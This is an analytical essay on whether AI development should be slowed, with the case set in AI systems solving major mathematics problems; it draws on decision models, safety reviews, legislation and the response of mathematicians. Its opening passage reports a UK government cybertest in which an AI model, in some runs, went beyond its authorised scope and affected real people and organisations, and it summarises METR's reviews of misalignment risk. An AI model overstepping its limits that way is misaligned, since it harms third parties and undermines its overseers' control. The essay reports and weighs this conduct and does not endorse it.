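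A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to blame on a setup mistake, because the testers had enabled internet access on purpose. They asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards found on Anthropic's general-release models and had asked the model to hack. These incidents show that models can overstep their instructions when they pursue a goal, but not that any model wants power. Amodei's forecast about the internet is an extrapolation from them.

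The most useful evidence for the debate on slowing comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

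Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. But if the main protection is that models can't yet do enough damage, each gain in capability weakens it. Slowing those gains would preserve that protection while researchers looked for something better.

METR also examined how much AI is speeding up AI research itself, which Amodei gives as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again rates the risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic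 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, in which models failed at open-ended AI research, suggest that runaway acceleration was not under way in the middle of the year.

Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported in September that a researcher at the company put the chance above 10%. The Fellows who wrote to the Royal Society a week later were responding to warnings of this kind. Such figures are guesses by well-informed people. They make it hard to treat the risk as zero, but they can't establish whether it is 10% or 1%.

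Many people no longer trust AI companies' assurances. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, who include the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatories.

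The signatories disagree about how fast AI should advance. Nate Soares wants a global ban on advanced AI, while Guillaume Verdon is known for campaigning to speed AI up. Their signatures are therefore evidence of distrust in one company, and the statement contains no request to slow down. That distrust is still relevant to whether AI should be slowed, because much of the evidence that current models are safe comes from the companies that sell them.

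Some AI companies perform worse than Anthropic by outside measures. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers add their own controls, and warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The institute is hardly neutral, since it organised the 2023 call for a pause, but its grades may still be right.

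### Jobs, power and institutions

AI could cause serious social harm while doing exactly what its owners want. Aguirre argues that many of his worries would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because companies want general-purpose AI largely to replace workers.

The employment data from 2025 were mixed. Economists at Stanford found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption across the American labour market. Both findings can be true, since young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither study covers the much stronger models of 2026.

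The speed of job losses matters as well as their size. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of an occupation retires each year. If AI removed a fifth of the occupation's jobs over ten years, about 2% would go each year, so employers could mostly stop hiring and let people retire. Over two years, 10% would go each year, and many people would lose their jobs mid-career. A slowdown would help these workers even if it saved no jobs in the long run. It would help students less, because they would still find few job openings.

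Slowing AI to protect workers, however, could also delay medical discoveries. A government could avoid that delay by extending unemployment benefits or paying for retraining instead. The argument for slowing is strongest if change comes too fast for such programmes to work, which would depend on AI capabilities continuing to grow at their 2026 pace.

A second social worry is that a few companies will become too powerful. In November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share listing ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Aguirre fears that a handful of companies could absorb huge parts of economic and social life, then take over governments or fall under their control. Slowing would give legislators more time to respond, but it could also entrench the leading companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's concern about a commercial race but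 notes that his company, Anthropic, is winning it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

It also matters who decides, because people's interests differ. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. So an ageing billionaire who hopes AI will cure old age may want to go faster than is good for everyone else.

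Institutions also need time to adapt. Even Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. A university might take several years to change what it accepts as a doctoral thesis, and developers may replace their models many times in that period. If AI development slowed and universities and courts used the extra time, they could see the effects of one generation of AI before the next arrived.

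### Are the risks overstated, and does delay kill?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks opponents of AI pick whatever argument will alarm people. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he describes a British group that tested different messages and found that warnings about extinction mostly failed, while warnings about war, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children worked better. He also accuses companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they needed to make because they overhired during the pandemic.

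A worry can be justified even if campaigners chose it because it polls well. But Ng's point about layoffs is a reason to distrust employers' explanations for them and look instead at payroll data like Stanford's.

His most serious argument is that exaggerated fears of nuclear power kept countries from building reactors, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution other fuels caused. This example shows that caution can cause deaths, but not whether fears about AI are also exaggerated, and even the worst reactor accident could not kill everyone.

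The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many people take AI risk seriously, now also stresses the harm of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. He argues that waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

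The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient chooses surgery for herself, whereas a company that launches a dangerous system chooses for everyone, including people who would rather live out an ordinary life than take the risk. Still, a slowdown is also a choice made for everyone, and some of the people it affects are dying. Weighing the two requires judging how much risk the benefits are worth.

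### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* each year, but that each year of using it carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. It is worth using the AI for another year as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

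Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption, *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing it brings, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from consuming slightly more. The ratio *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is therefore the expected loss of life from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain in living standards. Population size cancels out because everyone shares both the growth and the danger.

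Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth (*g*) and a 1% yearly risk of extinction (*δ*), people should keep using it until *v* rises to *g*/*δ*, which is 10.

The value of life, *v*, rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, *v* grows with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about a third. If *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. In that case, *v* reaches 10 once people are 57% richer, which takes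 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

A small change in the risk matters just as much. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

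| Curvature of utility (*γ*) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can make people only so much better off. Longer life can justify more risk, because a person who might die in a catastrophe gains extra years of the same life she is risking. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

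Economists often use values of *γ* above 1, and at those values the prospect of greater wealth is a weak reason to hurry. The case for speed then depends on very large medical advances, such as doubling the human lifespan. So far the evidence for such advances is mostly prediction, and Insilico's lung drug falls far short of them.

In the model, the choice is between using AI and refusing it, and the risk is fixed. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk can fall. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow pauses, and in August 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden some of the best solutions. The corrected results show that a pause is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that, because it also ends everything people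 might have gone on to do, should accept less risk than the table allows.

### Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption, and considers only people who are already alive. He begins with an all-or-nothing choice. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

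(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting such a risk. Few people would take a 96% chance of dying tomorrow in exchange for a 4% chance of living to 1,400. The highest acceptable risk also depends heavily on how much AI would extend life. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

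His next model concerns timing, which is closer to what a slowdown would change. Each year of waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but more people die of ordinary causes before the benefits arrive. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

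(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With his assumptions, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 2% a year | Risk shrinks by 10% a year | Risk shrinks by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety work progresses quickly, delays are short because the work is soon done. When it progresses very slowly, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is usually better. Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety work reduces it at a moderate or slow pace.

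Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because it simplifies when people die. To give people an average of 40 more years, it assumes that 2.5% of them die every year, starting now. But the world's population is fairly young, and 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of people a year. Most of the deaths that the model places in the next few years will happen decades later. With the actual death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year rises from 8 months to roughly ten years.

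If life after superintelligence would also be much better than life now, people should wait less. If they care less about the distant future, or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth, they should usually wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than healthy people in rich countries, so giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour launching sooner. Counting future generations would favour waiting longer, because a catastrophe would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would only postpone them.

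Bostrom also suggests moving quickly until a dangerous system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can examine the system itself, and to slow down when they have solved the easier problems. Amodei makes a similar argument for slowing now, and differs from Bostrom mainly over how close such a system is. He regards current models as very valuable for safety research, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

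In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is somewhat unfair, since the paper recommends a pause, but people may well remember only the 97% figure.

### A simple inequality

The main considerations fit in one line. A delay of *d* years is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *V* + *d* × *H* > *d* × *B*.

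Δ*p* is the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe, and *V* is the value a catastrophe would destroy. *H* is the value of the human research preserved by each year of delay, and *B* is the benefit lost in each year of delay. *B* includes social effects, so if slower change spares workers some hardship, *B* is smaller.

If we measure everything in lives and count only people alive today, *V* is about 8 billion. If we also leave out human research for the moment, *H* is zero, and a one-year delay is worthwhile when Δ*p* is more than *B*/*V*.

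| Lives lost through a one-year delay (*B*) | Smallest reduction in risk that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 47,000 (the pancreatic cancer drug in the earlier example) | 0.0006 percentage points, or 1 in 170,000 |
| 600,000 (treatments that would prevent 1% of deaths) | 0.0075 percentage points, or 1 in 13,000 |
| 60 million (AI would prevent every death) | 0.75 percentage points, or 1 in 133 |

Someone who thinks the risk is 10%, and that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, gets a Δ*p* of one percentage point. That would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than the most generous estimate of *B*. Someone who shares Ng's scepticism might put the risk at 1 in 10,000. Removing a tenth of that would save 80,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than 600,000, so the delay would do more harm than good. Counting years of life instead of lives barely changes this, because a longer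 future raises the losses from a catastrophe and from a delayed cure by about the same factor.

The important number is Δ*p*, the amount by which slowing reduces the risk, rather than the risk itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. If they waste the year, Δ*p* is zero however dangerous AI is. It could also be negative, for instance if less careful rivals went ahead.

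If the risk is 1% and a year's work removes a hundredth of it, the gain is 800,000 lives, slightly more than the 600,000 in the middle row. Critics may object that multiplying 8 billion lives by a made-up probability can justify anything. That is a fair complaint when an argument needs only a one-in-a-million chance, but the reduction needed here is small without being far-fetched. METR found that limited capability was the main protection, so it is reasonable to think that the risk will rise as models improve, and that some of the rise is avoidable.

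The calculation supports delays of very different lengths, however. Take a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year. If each year of delay leads to 60 million deaths, the first three years are worthwhile and the fourth is not. If it leads to 600,000, the delay remains worthwhile for 47 years. Few people who signed the 2023 letter had such a long delay in mind. It would be justified only if safety work kept reducing the risk at the same rate for half a century, and Bostrom is probably right that it would not. This favours a slowdown that governments review every year or two, and continue only if safety has really improved since the last review.

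Now suppose a slowdown does nothing for safety, so Δ*p* is zero. The first term disappears, *d* cancels from both sides, and the condition becomes

*H* > *B*.

The length of the delay no longer matters. A year of preserved human research (*H*) has to be worth more than everything AI would have delivered in that year (*B*). If *B* is 600,000 lives, hardly anyone who loves mathematics would claim that the research is worth more. If the restraint covers only some famous problems in pure mathematics, *B* is close to zero, and a modest value for *H* is enough to justify it.

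### If the loss is permanent, or has no price

The inequality assumes that human research loses *H* for each year without a delay and then recovers. Some losses might not be reversible, such as a tradition of research that dies out because most supervisors have stopped taking students. Let *K* be the total value that would be lost in this way, and Δ*q* the amount by which a delay lowers the chance of losing it. With Δ*p* still at zero, the condition becomes

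Δ*q* × *K* + *d* × *H* > *d* × *B*.

Suppose someone values a year of human research as highly as 100,000 lives, which is extraordinarily high. A one-year delay that causes 600,000 deaths still fails the simple test by 500,000 lives. But if the risk is losing the tradition for 200 years, *K* is 20 million lives. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 2.5 percentage points, since 2.5% of 20 million is 500,000.

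Permanence therefore greatly strengthens the case for slowing, but only where a delay would prevent the loss. A delay only postpones the loss of first discoveries, so Δ*q* is zero for them. A delay is more likely to prevent the loss of research training, but Δ*q* should exclude anything universities could achieve without a slowdown.

Many people will object to measuring the value of mathematics in lives at all. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, one commenter similarly objected that a sum of life-years leaves out other things ordinary people care about, such as living in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that he meant the calculation as one part of a larger moral view. Human understanding would belong in another part of that view.

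Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equal either. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz suggested testing for this by imagining a slight improvement to one option. If the two were equal, the improved option would now be better. If neither option is better even after the improvement, they are incommensurable. For example, a student who can't decide between medicine and mathematics would probably still be undecided if medicine paid another £100 a year.

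If human research and medical benefits are like this, nobody can calculate whether *H* exceeds *B*. That doesn't mean that research should take priority, or that all choices are equally good. We can still tell that saving 600,000 people is more important than letting one professor finish a proof. And when a slowdown would save more lives through safety than would be lost to delayed treatments, it is justified without counting *H*, so people who disagree about the value of mathematics can still support it.

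The decision is hard when the safety gains from slowing AI nearly equal the benefits lost, or when safety is not at stake and the lost benefits are modest. A society then has to decide what it is willing to give up, as it does when it funds an orchestra with money that could have gone to a hospital. It might decide to keep at least some living tradition of human research and look for the way to do so that harms patients least. That would rarely be a limit on every general-purpose model.

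## Could slowing be made to work, and would milder measures do?

A slowdown that looks worthwhile when everyone complies could do harm if only the most careful developers obey it. People who mainly want to protect human research could instead change how companies and universities use AI in mathematics, without limiting its general capabilities.

### Is slowing AI hopeless?

People who fear advanced AI have often assumed that nobody could slow it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that they apply a double standard. Many of them spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence, which nobody knew how to do, but dismissed slowing AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

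Grace points out that societies already hold back many valuable technologies. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, although no treaty bans it in every country. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people worldwide died of it each year. The vaccine ban shows that restraint can last for decades despite strong reasons to go ahead, but it is an awkward example for anyone who wants to slow AI because it also shows that restraint can kill many people.

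Coordination is also possible without a world government. Funders can move money to safer work, researchers can refuse certain projects, and governments can restrict chip sales. Grace thinks people too often assume that if they can't stop AI forever, they can't delay it at all, even by two years.

All this makes slowing AI worth considering, but AI is harder to slow than most of Grace's examples. Investors never put much money into human cloning, whereas they value Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion.

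A common objection is that rivals would carry on. In the blogger Scott Alexander's version, as Grace summarises it, campaigners mostly slow American companies, and developers elsewhere overtake them. The same could happen within one country. Criticism tends to influence the companies that care about safety, so reckless ones might overtake them.

Another objection is that unused computing power would build up during a pause. Suppose the largest training run normally triples in size each year, and governments ban larger runs for two years while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, a developer could jump to a run nine times as large as the last one. Training runs would almost at once be as large as if there had been no ban, and nobody would have had the chance to study a model of intermediate size.

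The jump would probably be smaller than that, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. Governments could also lift the ban gradually. If they let the size of the largest training run triple each year from where it stopped, AI would stay about two years behind where it would have been. The objection is therefore strong against a pause that ends suddenly, but weak against a limit on the rate of growth.

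### Why each laboratory publishes first

Two laboratories can both rush to publish even when both would prefer to wait. In this hypothetical case, Alpha and Beta have each proved the same famous conjecture. Each can publish now or spend six months writing a readable account with proper citations. The invented numbers below show how much each laboratory values each outcome.

| | Beta waits | Beta publishes now |
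|---|---|---|
| **Alpha waits** | Alpha 3, Beta 3 | Alpha 0, Beta 4 |
| **Alpha publishes now** | Alpha 4, Beta 0 | Alpha 1, Beta 1 |

If Beta waits, Alpha gets 4 by publishing and 3 by waiting. If Beta publishes, Alpha gets 1 by publishing and nothing by waiting. Whatever Beta does, Alpha does better by publishing, and the same is true of Beta. So they both publish and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

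A promise to wait changes nothing if there is no penalty for breaking it. A law could change the result by fining a laboratory that publishes early. In this example, publishing is always worth 1 more than waiting, so any fine above 1 makes both laboratories wait. If the authorities catch only half of all violations, the fine has to be above 2.

The laboratories might also keep an agreement without a law if they expect to compete again. Let *p* be the chance that another such conjecture comes up after each one, and suppose that once either laboratory breaks the agreement, neither ever waits again. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *p*) in total and breaking it is worth 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so keeping it is at least as good when *p* is one third or more. Mathematics has plenty of conjectures, so an agreement about publishing proofs could plausibly last. But a race to build AI that improves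 itself might have only one round, because the winner could get too far ahead for anyone to retaliate.

Outsiders make any agreement harder. If a third laboratory has a chance *r* of publishing during the six months and leaving both with nothing, waiting together is worth 3 × (1 − *r*) to each. That beats publishing together only if *r* is below two thirds. Anthropic and OpenAI posted their proofs of VP≠VNP on the same day, so a laboratory may have good reason to think someone else is close.

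Grace doubts that AI developers face payoffs like these. If a laboratory's managers believed that rushing might kill them too, they would value getting ahead less. If going first were worth 2 instead of 4, Alpha would wait whenever it expected Beta to wait, and a credible agreement would be enough without a fine. Persuading developers that the danger is real can therefore make slowing easier to agree on. It wouldn't stop them racing for a theorem, because publishing a proof early doesn't endanger the publisher.

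### What the bills in Congress would allow

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The bills differ in how much else they would require. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

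Only that last power would directly slow AI in the strict sense. A rule about releases would not have stopped OpenAI from proving the Navier–Stokes result, because the company used an unreleased internal model. Evaluators inside the company might at least have known about the model. A limit on growth could also prevent the sudden jump that might follow a pause, but enforcing it would require a good enough measure of capability. A model can be superhuman at proving theorems and still fail at open-ended research, so a single score would be easy to dispute.

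Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals sensible but promised to revise them after an angry reaction from safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

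Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for slowing frontier AI. The draft is a good reason not to let developers write the rules, but it doesn't prove that he was insincere, since a company can want a slowdown that binds everyone and still dislike a particular regulator.

These bills are about danger. A regulator could not use Anthropic's threshold to protect a tradition of research, however valuable, because losing it would not injure anyone. A limit on growth might give mathematicians some time, but only for as long as safety justified it.

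### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have stopped dangerous work before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. Berg's group worked under the US National Academy of Sciences and had no power to punish anyone, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

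In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside, but that a few experiments should still not go ahead. The voluntary pause had lasted about seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned similar precautions into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed many of them as the experiments proved safer than scientists had feared.

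The pause gave scientists time to agree on rules, and the delay to medicine was modest. By 1978 researchers had used bacteria to make human insulin. Nobody can say that the pause prevented an epidemic, because there may never have been much danger of one.

The US government ordered the other pause. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The National Institutes of Health halted 21 projects, then exempted ten of them. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after a little over three years, and replaced it with a review of each risky project before funding. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous research of this kind.

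The virus pause worked through grants, so it could not bind a private company or a foreign laboratory that didn't need American money. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a similar funding pause would stop university researchers but not OpenAI. Asilomar relied on a small community of scientists who read each other's papers and did not yet have many commercial interests in the work. AI companies keep many of their results secret and have enormous sums at stake.

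Both pauses also covered only a short list of biology experiments, and the officials and scientists involved had some idea of what precautions would let the work resume. An AI slowdown would be easier to defend if it were similarly narrow and had similar conditions for ending. Researchers don't yet know how to contain a very capable model as reliably as a laboratory can contain a bacterium, which strengthens the case for a pause but makes it harder to decide when to end one.

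Neither precedent supports restraint for the sake of researchers. Berg and his colleagues gave up their own experiments because other people might get hurt. Mathematicians who ask AI companies to leave their problems alone are asking someone else to give something up, so they can't expect the same trust.

### OpenAI asks for advice

The mathematicians who tried to influence OpenAI in September 2026 began with less power than Berg had. After the Fields medallists' declaration appeared, the company approached several of them about joining an external board. They instead formed the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members, who include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, are unpaid and can only give advice.

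OpenAI needed advice because it had a backlog of results. Its post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September) announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had settled more than 100 other long-standing problems. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026), a Fields medallist, admits that companies can ignore the group or use its name for publicity. But he had complained about how the companies published their results, and thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of them asked how to do better. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that a company with any interest in academic standards could have hired mathematicians to help it meet them.

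More than 600 people answered the group's request for views. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September. It begins with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for companies that continue such testing.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to publish it and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody does, the company should use its models to find and cite related work and rewrite the proof in a normal mathematical style. It should put the paper in a repository that no AI company controls and have the proof formalised as far as possible. For each result it should publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should also disclose how it chose the problems and how many similar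 ones the model failed to solve. It should pay for people to work out what the proofs mean, but let existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money.

OpenAI released its results a week later, in more than 700 papers. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the release as drawing on this advice, and in some ways it did. The company published statistics on the problems it had attempted and estimated that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences but didn't say how much it would spend.

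Other parts fell well short. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, not one for each result, and put the papers in its own GitHub repository while it looked for one that mathematicians would run. The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found "some tremendous ideas" in papers that were "atrociously written" and did not give proper credit. Fixing the citations and the writing would have taken longer than a week, but OpenAI had no obvious need to publish on 6 October.

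The company rejected the group's first request, saying it needed to keep testing internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) called the release "a demonstration of power" in its *Statements* (2026) and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association is right that the company used the group's name while refusing its first request. But the group's advice may still have been useful, since without it outsiders might not have learned that the model had failed on about nine problems in ten.

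A ban on such tests would do more than better citations to protect the supply of good problems, and it would do patients almost no harm. Its one serious drawback is that if companies stopped trying famous problems, the public would lose one of its clearest signs of how capable the models had become. The Fellows who wrote to the Royal Society, for example, judged the pace of AI partly by the problems it was solving. Companies could instead test their models on new questions that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, as First Proof did on a small scale.

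### Notice, delays and reserved problems

Giving notice would help people such as Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were already close to a result. A company could ask an independent office whether anyone was working on a problem, then leave it alone for a year. Researchers would have to trust the office, since a rumour of progress was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

A sealed record might solve part of this. Grace describes an arrangement from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others wanted to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. A journal could confirm it had accepted a result and record who had it first, but keep the details secret. Mathematicians could deposit partial results in the same way. This would protect their credit, but a company that never agreed to wait could still finish the proof before them. An office can also only notify people it knows about,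 which would favour established professors over a student working alone.

Delaying the release of a finished proof can leave other people working on a problem that has already been solved. AGMAI advises companies to release significant results as soon as they can do so responsibly. When it gave that advice, OpenAI had announced that it had solved many problems without identifying the solutions, so anyone working on a famous problem had to wonder whether the answer already existed. A company that spends a few months writing a readable explanation should either say nothing until it is ready or say clearly which problems it has solved. A delay of several years would mostly waste other people's time.

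Students need something different. In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Gireeja Ranade (2026), who teaches at Berkeley, describes a student who came to talk about the Navier–Stokes result the day after its announcement and said, "I really need some therapy." Another no longer felt like making any effort because the models could do everything. These are only two students, but they show that AI can discourage people before it solves any particular problem they might have worked on.

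Reserving open problems for students would help only if the students still wanted to solve them. It would also be almost impossible to enforce. Anyone with a subscription could give the reserved problems to a public model, and some people would do it just because they were reserved. Companies could make their models refuse, but a model that anyone can download would have no such limit.

As a milder measure, a supervisor could ask a model to check that a problem has a solution of about the right difficulty, then keep that solution from the student and give them a year to find one. This would make use of the same ability that threatens beginners' problems, and nobody outside the university would have to give up anything. The university would have to accept rediscovery as part of a doctorate. A student could still cheat, but this would mostly harm their own learning, as copying the answers to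 an exercise does.

### Slow maths and different rewards

Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, would rather slow down mathematicians than AI. *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026) compares AI to doping in sport, because a researcher who uses it can publish faster and others then feel they have to use it too. Gallagher doesn't blame only AI companies, since mathematicians had already turned their subject into a race by giving prizes and jobs to people with many papers in famous journals.

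Gallagher wants mathematicians to leave that race and take time to follow detours, write carefully and explain their work. They would give as much credit for an idea, a better proof or a careful rewriting as for the final step of an argument. As with slow food, other people could carry on as before, so this would not delay medical cures.

As with doping in sport, individual restraint is hard. If everyone else uses AI, a young researcher who refuses will probably publish less and lose out on jobs. AI use is also harder to police than doping, because there is no reliable equivalent of a blood test for a theorem. Gallagher's proposal would change the rewards for success, so it doesn't depend on catching anyone.

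A commenter called billjr worries that governments, especially in the United States, would lose interest in a slow subject. Mathematicians have told governments for decades that progress in mathematics helps the rest of science, and other scientists are now excited about AI. If funding collapsed, there would be even fewer jobs for young people. This is a strong objection to making slow maths the whole profession, but it is weaker if universities pay some people to explain results that other scientists want to use.

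In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the popular 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone might have thought of an idea. They introduce a problem before the definition that solves it, whereas a proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere. A motivated explanation can also begin with a natural but wrong idea and show how to repair it.

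Sanderson admits that no program can certify such an explanation, but a reader can check whether it makes clear where each new idea came from. Hiring committees already make less definite judgements than that. Sanderson's best evidence that they undervalue this work is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject that Gowers edited. It took about half of Gowers's working time for five years. Gowers said that having a Fields Medal made it easier to take on, and a researcher looking for a first permanent job could hardly have risked it.

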